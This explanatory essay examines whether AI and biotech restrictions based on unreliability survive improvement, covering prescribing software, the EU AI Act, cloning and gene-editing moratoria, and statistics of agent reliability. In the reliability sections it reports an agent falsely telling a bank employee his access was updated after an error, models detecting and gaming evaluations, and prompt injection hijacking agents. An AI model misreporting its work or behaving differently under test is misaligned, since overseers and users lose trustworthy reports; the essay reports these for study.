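# Do "not yet reliable enough" restrictions on AI uses last as AI improves?

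## What makes a restriction depend on reliability?

Governments, professional bodies and companies sometimes bar a use of a technology because the technology is not yet reliable enough. They consider the use premature rather than wrong. Scientists and officials have given this kind of reason for halting the gene editing of babies and some experiments on dangerous viruses. Similar reasoning underlies limits on uses of artificial intelligence (AI) such as police facial recognition, driverless cars, systems that prescribe medicine and weapons that pick their own targets. Restrictions of this kind imply that the use will be allowed once the technology is reliable enough. Because AI improves quickly, the people who set these limits may have to decide sooner than they expected whether to lift them.

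Two hypothetical hospitals, Northside and Southside, can each buy an AI system that prescribes medicine without a doctor's signature. Northside's rule is "not until it errs less often than a doctor", and Southside's is "never, because a person must decide". For now the rules have the same effect, since neither hospital lets the software prescribe.

Northside has a **reliability-contingent restriction**, which limits a use for the stated reason that the technology does not yet work dependably enough. Southside has a **principled restriction**, whose stated reason would remain even if the technology worked perfectly. The two differ in whether the people who made the rule would lift it if the failure rate fell to the required level. Northside would, if it was sincere, but Southside would not. The wording of a rule is only a clue to what those people would do, because a hospital board can write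 "not until" and privately mean "never".

Failure rates are easy to confuse with how impressive a system is. **Capability** is what a system can do at its best or on average. **Reliability** is how rarely it fails under the conditions in which people will use it. Suppose that doctors make a harmful error once in 1,000 prescriptions, and that the software makes one in 3,000 on textbook cases but one in 200 for elderly patients who already take ten drugs. The software would beat the doctors in an exam and do worse than they do on a geriatric ward. (Showing that a rare failure really is rare is a statistical problem of its own.)

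Northside's rule also needs a **comparison standard**, the performance the system must match. "A doctor" might mean an average doctor or a careful one with time to check, and their performance could differ widely. Some reasons are about reliability in form but set a standard that hardly any product with many users could meet. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), a study of how people judge possible AI uses, one participant approved of an AI lifestyle coach but would change their mind if "it caused harm to even one person".

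*Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes an October 2025 working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard, who put a version of the "lift it tomorrow" question to 2,357 US adults. Participants rated jobs drawn from a list of 940, first with AI as it is and then imagining AI that does the job better than people and for less money. The share of occupations with public support for automation rose from 30% to 58%. Clergy, childcare workers and therapists stayed off limits however good the AI. The imagined AI was also cheaper, so the increase doesn't reflect reliability alone. Even with the imagined AI, 42% of occupations lacked support, although Friis and Riley describe the off-limits group as small. For many jobs, then, the remaining doubts probably fit neither type neatly.

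A survey that records only how strongly people object to an AI use cannot show whether they would accept it if it performed better. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of opinion in nine countries, measured agreement with three statements: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. The paper notes that identifying opposition based on expected results would require other questions that vary the performance or the civilian harm. In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered an experiment along those lines with about 1,500 US adults. They plan to look for each person's switching point, the smallest improvement that would lead them to accept, for example, an AI judge. Someone who would not accept one at any level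 of performance objects on principle.

### Rules with both reasons in them

Few real rules rest on a single reason, as the two hospitals' rules do. The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in schools. In *Recital 44*, the paragraph of the preamble that explains the ban, lawmakers first argued that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that the systems suffer from "limited reliability". They then added that such systems can intrude on people's rights, and that workers and students are in a weak position against employers and schools.

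The EU's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education might remain justified even if the technology became reliable, though the AI Act's text does not settle this. The ban exempts systems for medical or safety purposes, and outside work and education the Act classes emotion recognition as "high-risk", which means firms may sell it if they meet certain requirements. The software is presumably no more accurate in a clinic or at a border than in an office, so the reason for singling out workplaces and schools must be the imbalance of power there. That reason would still apply if the software were perfectly accurate.

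Individuals also mix their reasons. *Why (not) use AI?* asked participants what would change their verdict on a use, and 53.3% named how well the system functions, 42.3% named effects on society such as lost jobs, and 31.8% named the way people would use it. These shares add up to well over 100%, so many participants must have had more than one condition. Fixing the system's errors could remove one of their objections but would still leave others.

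While a technology works badly, people worried about its mistakes and people worried about dignity can support the same restriction without finding out whether the other group would still support it if the technology improved. Once mistakes become rare, the people worried about mistakes switch to opposing the restriction.

### What a temporary halt needs

A **moratorium** is a halt intended to be temporary, imposed by law, funding rule or agreement. To end it for the right reason, its makers have to settle beforehand what would count as good enough, who decides, and how to stop anyone from going ahead in the meantime.

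The **exit criterion** is the stated condition under which the makers of a restriction will lift it. Without one, supporters of the use can declare it ready after one good demonstration, and opponents can say "not yet" indefinitely. Reliability is among the reasons for the EU's emotion-recognition ban, but no level of reliability would end it. The European Commission's (2026) *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, the first yearly review of the AI Act's bans, set two conditions for reopening the list: harmful new practices had appeared that the list missed, and other EU law did not cover them. These conditions can only make the list longer. The Act does let the Commission remove a use from the high-risk list, but only if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission explains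 the difference by saying that banned practices violate rights "by their inherent nature". This treats every ban as a matter of principle, including the emotion-recognition ban, whose official explanation begins with the technology's weak scientific basis.

The **verification body** is whoever is assigned to judge whether the exit criterion is met. Without one, interested parties judge for themselves. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, favour an eventual worldwide halt on the most advanced AI development "until the field achieves justified confidence" that it can resume without catastrophic risk. They think that reaching this point might take decades. The criterion is demanding, but "the field" cannot issue a finding. It includes companies that would profit from resuming and researchers who might never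 think the confidence justified, and the two groups would disagree about whether the criterion was met. Barnett and Scher do list institutional design among the questions that still need research.

A **binding commitment** is a promise that carries legal, contractual, financial or reputational penalties if broken. Without one, the least cautious party moves first, and the others follow when they see it gain customers or prestige.

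In an older case, a careful body got much of this right but still left a gap. Months after scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission (1997) concluded in *Recommendations of the Commission* that nobody should use the technique to create a child "at this time", because it was not safe. An existing moratorium covered only federal funding, and the commission could only ask private clinics to comply voluntarily, so it called for a law. It wanted the law to include a **sunset clause**, which would end the ban after three to five years unless lawmakers renewed it. Before then, an oversight body was to report on the science and the ethics.

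That gave the proposal a verification body and, with the law, a binding commitment. It had no exit criterion in the strict sense, because the commission did not say how few miscarriages or deformities would make cloning safe enough. The sunset clause was tied only to a date, so if Congress had passed such a law and then failed to act in time, the ban would have lapsed even if the technique was still dangerous.

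The commission's restriction did not cut off the evidence needed to end it, because the commission left animal cloning free to continue and expected the safety data to come from there. Five years later the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, took a harder line. According to its executive director, in *To Clone or Not to Clone*, written for the Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity, the Council argued that no one could ever safely attempt to clone a child. Even after good results in other mammals, it argued, the first child and the woman carrying it would be subjects of an experiment with unknown risks. A safety reason in this form has the same effect as a principled one, because no improvement in the failure rate could ever be enough to end the restriction.

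### Four ways it can end, or not end

Reliability-contingent restrictions can go four ways, and Northside's rule could go any of them.

| Outcome | Exit criterion | Restriction | At Northside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planned lifting** | Shown to be met | Ends | A panel finds that the software errs less often than the doctors, and the hospital lets it prescribe. |
| **Erosion** | Not shown to be met | Loses its force | Short of staff, the hospital has doctors sign the software's prescriptions in bulk, unread. |
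| **Holding for the original reason** | Not met | Stays | The panel finds too many errors with elderly patients, and the hospital keeps the rule. |
| **Holding after a change of reason** | Met, or nearly | Stays | The software now beats the doctors, and the hospital keeps the rule because patients deserve a human decision. |

How long a restriction lasts is a poor measure of whether it worked. If the software makes half as many errors as the doctors and the rule stays anyway, patients suffer mistakes that the hospital could have prevented. A rule that ends because of good evidence that the software is reliable has done what its makers wanted. If the hospital just stops enforcing the rule, it may do no damage if the software happens to be good, but the hospital won't have known that at the time, and it will be no better prepared to judge the next product.

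A restriction is harder to judge when the reason given for it changes. The new reason may be an excuse for never keeping a promise to lift the restriction, or it may be the considered view that a moratorium was meant to allow time for. It helps to check whether the new reason was on record before the old one weakened, as it was with cloning. In 1997 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission wrote that psychological harm to the child and damage to social values might justify a ban later on, and that these concerns needed more debate. The Council argued on such wider grounds in 2002, while cloning was still plainly dangerous. It also distinguished between a ban and a moratorium. The Scientist's *Bioethics council still divided* reported that the members unanimously supported a ban on cloning to produce children, while 10 of the 18 wanted only a four-year moratorium on cloning for medical research,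 on which they still disagreed.

### Why people choose a reason that can expire

A restriction based on reliability can win support from people who disagree about whether the use is wrong in itself. The 1997 commission had found religious thinkers divided between those who considered cloning a child intrinsically immoral and those who could accept it in some circumstances under strict rules. Both groups could agree that it was unsafe. The Washington Post, as quoted by Baptist Press, reported that the commission had aimed for "the common ground of safety concerns". Pat Mooney, who directed the campaign group RAFI, complained in a statement that the ETC Group has kept online that the commission had sidestepped the hard ethical issues and left only a question of safety for mother and embryo.

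A reliability argument also depends on evidence, since anyone who disputes a failure rate has to bring data. It is also easy to defend to people who do not share the restrictor's morals. The commission thought the danger to the child might justify prohibiting cloning even if cloning counted as exercising a fundamental right to procreate, an argument a court would have had to weigh. A supplier can use the same reasoning with a customer by calling its own product unfit for the job. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) made this argument about fully autonomous weapons on behalf of the AI company Anthropic, but refused mass domestic surveillance on principle.

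A restriction based on unreliability can lose its justification as the technology improves. *The Ethics of "Reproductive" Cloning* (2002), a staff paper for the President's Council, notes that people who object only to the danger have nothing against cloning itself, and that theirs "may in time become a vanishing objection". Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), gave the same warning to campaigners against weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Most of those campaigners argued first that such weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer thought this was true and likely to stay true for some time, but they saw a "possible expiration date" on the argument. They also disliked its concession that machines may kill soldiers as long as they spare everyone else. They wanted the campaign to rest on human dignity, because better targeting would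 not answer that objection. Critics replied that dignity has no agreed definition, and Rosert and Sauer admitted that it was not a crucial point of reference in the UN forum where governments were then discussing these weapons.

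## How can a system be shown to be reliable enough?

Northside's board wants its prescribing software to make mistakes less often than a doctor, so someone has to measure the software's error rate. AI developers more often publish an average score, the share of tasks a system gets right in a standard test (a benchmark).

A system can have a high average score and still fail in ways that matter on a hospital ward. Some failures are rare. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases won't show up in about 61% of tests with 500 cases. Others appear only when conditions change. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, mentions image classifiers that fail when the lighting or background shifts. It also describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or database to hijack an AI agent, a system that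 carries out tasks by operating software itself. A benchmark that doesn't include such attacks doesn't test for that kind of failure.

Copies of one model can also fail together. Fifty hospitals running the same software may all make the same mistake with the same kind of unusual patient, whereas fifty doctors would make different mistakes. This makes one copy less useful as a check on another. Suppose the software writes a bad prescription once in 100 cases and a checker misses one bad prescription in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, a bad prescription gets through once in 10,000 cases. If the checker is a copy with the same blind spot, one could get through as often as once in 100 cases. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on one model could fail together, though they found little evidence of this so far in systems in use.

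Two systems with the same average can also differ in how they fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an accuracy score doesn't show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks or fails at random, or whether an error was a formatting slip or a deleted file. They borrowed a broader idea of reliability from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers also ask whether a system behaves the same way on repeat runs, copes with changed conditions, signals when it is likely to be wrong, and limits the severity of its worst failures. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues left severity out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters.

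### How often do AI agents repeat a success?

Researchers can test an agent's consistency by giving it each task several times and counting the tasks it completes every time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that in the 2024 benchmark that introduced this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of simulated retail customer-service tasks on a single try but only 25% on eight tries in a row.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They built 507 office-assistant tasks, such as refunds, changed bookings and insurance claims, and gave each task to each of 18 models 20 times. A simulated customer answered the model's questions. A program then checked the company's database, and the model passed only if it had made the right changes and no others.

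| Model | Average success | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

For unattended work, GPT-6 Astra is probably a better choice than GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 has the higher average. A company could hand over the 231 tasks that Astra always completes and keep the rest for staff. GPT-5.4 completed 462 of the tasks at least once, but a company couldn't safely leave it unattended on most of them.

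*ReliabilityBench* (2026) cautions that multiplying single-attempt success rates gives the chance of repeated success only if the attempts are independent. Multiplying an average rate across a mixed set of tasks can also mislead, because some tasks are easy for a model and others hopeless. An agent with a 58% chance on every attempt at every task would succeed 20 times in a row on about one task in 50,000, whereas Astra did so on almost half the tasks.

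Many of the failures looked like successes. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts and found that in 81% the agent had changed something in the records and then closed the conversation normally. In one case, a bank employee asked for a higher level of access to an internal application. The system rejected the agent's request with an error, but the agent told him it had updated his access. A manager who read only the final messages would have counted this as a success. The customers in the test were simulated and cooperative, so failure rates with real customers could differ.

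Some of the inconsistency comes from vague instructions. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate a desktop computer. One built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten tries and about 36% in all ten. When the researchers rewrote vague instructions to spell out what counted as success, its rate of three successes in a row rose from 45% to 58%. Cosmetic changes to the screen cut the same measure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61% to 56%. Removing the randomness from how models pick words helped two models and hurt a third.

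Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, running each task five times. They found only small gains in overall reliability despite large gains in accuracy. Models got better at judging how likely they were to be right and at following rules, but hardly better at repeating a success. Two benchmarks are limited evidence, and newer models may not fit the pattern. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 70 tasks on all 20 attempts, and its successor, Opus 5, passed 241.

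Measurements of consistency are unreliable when there are few runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. It also reports two rounds of testing on one model with identical settings, in which results varied on 25% of 87 tasks in one round and on 46% of 50 of those tasks in the other. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore treats a task's estimated success rate and the precision of that estimate as separate results. At 95% confidence, five successes in five runs are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 45%, and even 20 out of 20 only rules out rates above about 14%.

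### How many clean trials are enough?

Those limits come from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want to rule out a failure rate of *p* or worse choose a confidence level *C*, such as 95%, and run enough trials that a system that bad would come through clean only 5% of the time:

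(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*n* ≈ −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

At 95% confidence, the number of failure-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate. Northside's doctors make a harmful error once in 1,000 prescriptions. To show that the software is at least as good, the hospital would need about 3,000 prescriptions in a row without a harmful error. To show the same for elderly patients, it would need another 3,000 on the geriatric ward.

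A good system can easily fail this test. If the software's true rate of harmful errors were one in 3,000 prescriptions, a third of the doctors' rate, it would still have about a 63% chance of making at least one harmful error in a test of 3,000 prescriptions.

The best-known application of the rule is to driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3.0 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do so.

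If somebody dies during the test, the required distance goes up. Let *m* be the number of deaths expected during the test if the cars' death rate were exactly at the limit. With no deaths, *m* has to satisfy e⁻ᵐ = 0.05, which gives 3.0. With one death, the condition is e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*) = 0.05, which gives about 4.7, or roughly 435 million miles. With two, it is e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m* + *m*²/2) = 0.05, which gives about 6.3, or roughly 578 million miles.

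Showing that the cars are better than people, and by how much, takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were 20% safer, testers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving them safer. For cars 5% safer, the figure is 215 billion, because smaller differences take more evidence to detect. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimates of this kind, like those of the firms Mobileye and Volvo, rest on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula. It probably matters little for the estimates in the billions either, because testers would expect dozens of deaths over such distances.

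More common failures are much easier to study. The zero-failure distance is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries, which occur 77 times per 100 million miles, and 1.6 million miles for reported crashes. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015. The project, now called Waymo, had by its own count driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver as of June 2026. Kalra and Paddock had thought it impossible to drive that far before public release. Waymo did most of that driving after regulators let it carry passengers, so most of the evidence came from the use it was supposed to justify. Kalra and Paddock had expected something like this and recommended pilot projects with scheduled safety reviews. Utah's trial of AI prescribing, in which doctors check fewer prescriptions as the trial goes on, works in a similar way.

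### What breaks the calculation

The rule assumes that every trial tests the same system. A software update changes the system, so on the strictest reading the count restarts at zero. If a manufacturer updated its cars every six weeks, the 100-car fleet would drive about 2.5 million miles between updates, less than 1% of the required distance.

Nobody applies the rule quite so strictly, because an updated car is usually much like the old one. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher described redoing the calculation with colleagues to find how much accident-free driving adds to the confidence engineers already have from designing and checking the car. This approach seems closer to how companies work, and the group later extended it to allow for changes in the car or its use. The researcher concluded that strong claims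 remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. The researcher still found the simple calculation useful as a best case, because it shows how far some companies' safety claims go beyond their evidence.

Test conditions also have to resemble the conditions of use. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of retail tasks but only 8% of car insurance tasks, so testing it on retail work would have revealed little about how it would do in insurance. Bengio and colleagues note that leading models can pass medical exams, but cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Running more trials makes the measured failure rate more precise, but doesn't correct for unrepresentative test conditions. Deliberate attacks are harder still to account for, because attackers choose the inputs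 that make a system fail, so there is no fixed failure rate to estimate.

A language model may also behave differently in a test. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model produced reasoning that the task might be a test of whether it would mark work complete without doing it. If a model acts more carefully when its inputs look like a test, trials without failures show only how it behaves in tests, however many are run. Testers would need trials that the model cannot tell apart from ordinary work, or records of the work itself.

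### Better than whom?

Even a perfectly measured failure rate has to be compared with another rate before anyone can judge whether a system is reliable enough. Suppose Northside's software has written 40,000 prescriptions under supervision, with 24 harmful errors. Allowing for chance, the hospital can be 95% confident that the software's long-run rate is below 34 harmful errors per 40,000 prescriptions, and equally confident that it is above 16.

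| Comparison standard | Harmful errors per 40,000 | Verdict on the software |
|---|---|---|
| Average doctor | 40 | Better |
| Careful doctor with time to check | 20 | Too close to call |
| Doctor advised by the software | 10 | Worse |

All the doctors' figures except the first are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. Supporters of the software can quote the top row and opponents the bottom one, and both will be using the data correctly. The average doctor is a reasonable standard if the software would replace whoever is on duty. If the hospital could just as easily give every doctor the software as an adviser, the bottom row is the better comparison, because that is the alternative patients would lose.

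Driving has the same difficulty. Kalra and Paddock used a death rate that includes every driver and vehicle on American roads. Motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate, so leaving them out lowers the human death rate and raises the number of miles self-driving cars must drive to match it. Alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers cover only a small share of the miles, the death rate for sober drivers would be around 0.64 per 100 million miles, and the distance self-driving cars must cover without a death would rise to about 465 million miles.

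The human rate also changes over time. US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars got safer, so a driverless car that was safer than the 1994 average could have been less safe than the 2013 average. People also underreport injuries. Correcting for that raises the human injury rate from 77 to about 103 per 100 million miles, which makes it easier for a driverless car to match.

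The standard should depend on what people do with the output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own, because no one is there to catch the failures. For AI agents in finance, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the test runs begin and reporting each measure separately. Setting the minimums first would stop anyone from picking a row of Northside's table after seeing the 24 errors.

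### Can a weapon be reliable on its own?

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks it is often a mistake to ask for a system's failure rate. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, he replies to critics who say that weapons which choose their own targets cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. His first example is a rifle, which may almost never jam in a laboratory, jam more often in a swamp and still more often in a sandy desert. A marine who keeps sand out of the breech will also get better results than a novice. The rifle's reliability therefore depends on the task, place and user.

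Wood then argues that people can't rely on a system unless they can predict its behaviour, and that how well they can predict it depends on what they know. A dog may be perfectly predictable to its owner but not to a stranger. A missile that homes in on the strongest radio source nearby may well hit a civilian transmitter if fired near one, but Wood blames the people who launched it there, since the missile worked as designed. He concludes that testers should compare soldiers using autonomous weapons with soldiers using ordinary ones, and that doubts about reliability cannot support a blanket verdict on autonomous weapons.

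Much of this fits the evidence on software agents, whose results vary with the type of task, the wording of the instructions and the appearance of the screen. It also suggests that a good exit criterion should specify the task, the setting and the training of the people involved.

The inference from there to "no blanket verdict" is weaker, because a regulator can judge a system by its worst plausible conditions, as aviation authorities do when they require sensor tests at extreme temperatures. If reliability differs with every setting and crew, each combination also needs its own evidence. Five environments and four levels of training make 20 combinations, which would require 60,000 clean trials at 3,000 each. So while Wood's argument makes it harder for critics to condemn a weapon in general, it also makes it harder for an army to show that the weapon is reliable enough in any particular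 setting.

His treatment of the missile fits poorly with his own comparison. If soldiers and their weapons should be measured together, a strike on a civilian transmitter counts as a failure of the combination, whoever is to blame. The failure rate should include the mistakes that rushed or badly trained crews predictably make.

In a later paper, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) defends weapons that no one can guide or stop after launch, provided that commanders limit their targets and operations beforehand. He compares them to a thermostat, which remains under the control of the person who set it. He grants that a person who merely presses the button may not understand the machine or the situation. He also assumes that armies and manufacturers act in good faith, because rules would make no difference to people who ignore them. But many people who mean to follow the rules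 are tired, short of time or new to the equipment, and limits on use are partly meant for them.

### Assurance in critical uses

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that no combination of methods could ensure that general-purpose AI has the high reliability that critical domains require. Their review did not cover specialised systems such as driverless cars. But they found that systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025 and that many kinds of failure had become less likely. Developers can reduce failures, though not eliminate them, by training models on deliberately difficult inputs, connecting them to databases of facts, monitoring their actions and trying them out in closed environments. There are still few tests of how reliable agents are, and they are not standardised. Some problems, such as relying on outdated information, may show up only in real use.

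The review came out before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are much more consistent than earlier models. But each still failed at least once on more than half of Li and colleagues' business tasks, which were less dangerous than prescribing medicine or choosing targets.

Northside's rule does not depend on a guarantee, though, since software could err less often than a doctor and still make some mistakes.

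## What happened to the halt on gene-edited babies?

Since 2015, scientists have had a "not until" rule for gene-edited babies that requires more than Northside's rule does. Nobody is to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique is safe and society accepts its use. One scientist broke the rule in 2018. As far as anyone knows, no other team has done so, and no government has declared either condition met.

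Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen point. Doctors already edit the body cells of patients, and in 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first treatment based on the editing tool CRISPR, for sickle cell disease. Patients do not pass those edits on to their children. Heritable editing alters eggs, sperm or embryos, so the change can reach every cell of the future child, including the cells that will make its own eggs or sperm. Later generations can then inherit both the correction and any mistakes.

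### Why an edited embryo is hard to inspect

The original form of CRISPR uses a guide molecule to lead a protein to a matching stretch of DNA. The protein cuts both strands, and the cell repairs the cut. Scientists try to steer the repair so that it leaves the sequence they want. Sometimes the protein also cuts DNA that resembles the target, causing off-target changes. The repair can also go wrong at the intended site, especially in early human embryos. Earlier studies found chromosome errors in up to half of an embryo's cells after such cuts, according to *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

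Mosaicism is a mixture of differently edited cells in one embryo. A fertilised egg copies its DNA before it divides, so an editor that acts after the copying has four copies of the gene to change instead of two. It may change only some of them, and the cells that descend from the egg then differ.

Testing can miss a faulty edit in a mosaic embryo, where only some cells carry it. A fertility clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing when the embryo is five or six days old. If one cell in ten carries the faulty edit, the faulty cells are scattered at random, and the clinic takes five cells, the chance that all five are sound and the test misses the fault is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Clinics also usually take the cells from the outer layer, which forms the placenta, rather than from the inner cells that form the fetus.

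### Two conditions and nobody to certify them

In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on gene editing in Washington. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organising committee, chaired by the biologist David Baltimore, called any use of heritable editing in patients irresponsible until two conditions were met. Researchers had to resolve the safety and efficacy issues, weighing the risks against the benefits and the alternatives, and there had to be "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. The committee also wanted regulators to oversee any use, and it advised revisiting the question regularly. Later committees have kept revising this formula.

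The safety condition made the restriction depend on reliability, and the consensus condition made it partly a matter of principle. The committee's concerns were similarly mixed, starting with off-target changes and mosaicism, then the difficulty of removing an edit from the population once it had spread, the danger that genetic "enhancement" would widen inequality, and the morality of deliberately altering human evolution.

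The committee did not say who would verify that either condition had been met. Safety looks easier to certify, since drug regulators routinely judge that kind of evidence. But they normally do so by approving small trials in volunteers, and here, as the President's Council objected about cloning, the first child would be the experiment. A later commission of the academies conceded that only human use could fully establish whether the technique was safe. Kalra and Paddock found the same problem with driverless cars, but a city can take an unsafe car off the road.

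Consensus is even harder to establish, because the committee did not say how many people had to agree, or whether the consensus had to be national or worldwide. Opinion polls can't settle it either, since supporters and opponents could each claim a consensus from the same survey. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, in which majorities everywhere favoured gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, published Pew polling of this kind when he was looking for an embryo-editing venture to back. In the same survey, majorities in 16 of the 20 countries called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

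Sam Riedijk, a medical psychologist in the Netherlands, leads a programme of public dialogues on gene-edited babies. In 2024 her group reviewed ten years of studies of public opinion and found that participants tended to be white and highly educated. Researchers often asked people whether they approved of a use without asking about the values behind their answers. Open-ended dialogues can bring out those values, but they don't produce a verdict that a regulator could act on.

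### How the conditions changed

A committee of the two US academies went further in 2017. It concluded that trials could be permitted in future, but only for serious conditions and under strict oversight, according to the National Academies' *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017). Technology Networks' *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Germline Editing Could Be Allowed* reported the committee as saying that caution does not mean prohibition. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report* called this position a striking departure from the laws of dozens of countries that ban heritable genome editing.

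At the academies' second summit, held in Hong Kong in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twins had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The organising committee called the news "deeply disturbing" and asked for an independent check of his claim. It faulted him for a weak medical reason, a poorly designed study, inadequate protection for the participants, and secrecy.

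In the same document, the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the committee also said it was time to define a path towards clinical trials. Starting them would still be irresponsible, but heritable editing could become acceptable if scientists dealt with the risks and met further criteria: independent oversight, a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative, long-term follow-up and "attention to societal effects". Three years earlier the requirement had been consensus, which depends on other people agreeing, whereas a regulator can pay attention to societal effects on its own. The committee expected public acceptance to vary between countries, and treated this as a reason why policies would differ, not as a reason to wait.

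Some scientists wanted a firmer stop. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including inventors of CRISPR, published a three-stage proposal in Nature (Reints, *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*, 2019). Governments would first declare publicly that they would not allow any clinical use of heritable genome editing for a fixed period. The group thought five years might be suitable (*New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*, 2019). Countries would use that time to build an international framework, perhaps with a coordinating body under the World Health Organization (WHO) to discuss any nation's plan to permit a specific edit. After that, anyone who proposed to create an edited baby would have to give the public about two years' notice, so that other countries could debate the plan first (WHYY, *Call for global moratorium on creating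 gene-edited babies*).

Like the cloning ban proposed in 1997, this moratorium would have ended on a set date, whatever the state of the science. It would have relied on governments' concern for their reputations, since any government that broke its word or skipped the notice would have done so publicly. Nature's editors did not explicitly endorse the idea and argued for an open registry of approved basic research. Governments never made the joint pledge. If they had made it that spring, a five-year moratorium would have ended in 2024.

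He's experiment also led the US academies and Britain's Royal Society to set up a commission with members from ten countries. In the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), the commission wrote the first exit criterion detailed enough to test a result against. It began with who could be treated, should a country decide to allow editing at all:

- The disease must be serious and caused by a single gene.
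- Doctors may only change the faulty gene to a version that is common in the population and known to be harmless.
- Nobody may be born from an edited embryo that did not carry the disease in the first place.
- The parents must have no chance of a healthy child that is genetically theirs, or a very poor one. The commission defined very poor as 25% or fewer unaffected embryos, plus at least one failed attempt at testing embryos and choosing a healthy one.

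The commission then listed what laboratory work on embryos had to show before anyone attempted a pregnancy. Much of the list compared edited embryos with others. They should have no significant excess of new mutations over unedited embryos, and no more chromosome errors than embryos from ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Other parts were vague. For example, the evidence had to come from a "significant cohort" of embryos, but the commission gave no number. The commission also required that every cell of an embryo carry the right edit, which no available test could confirm, and it found it difficult to imagine a method that could do so before implantation.

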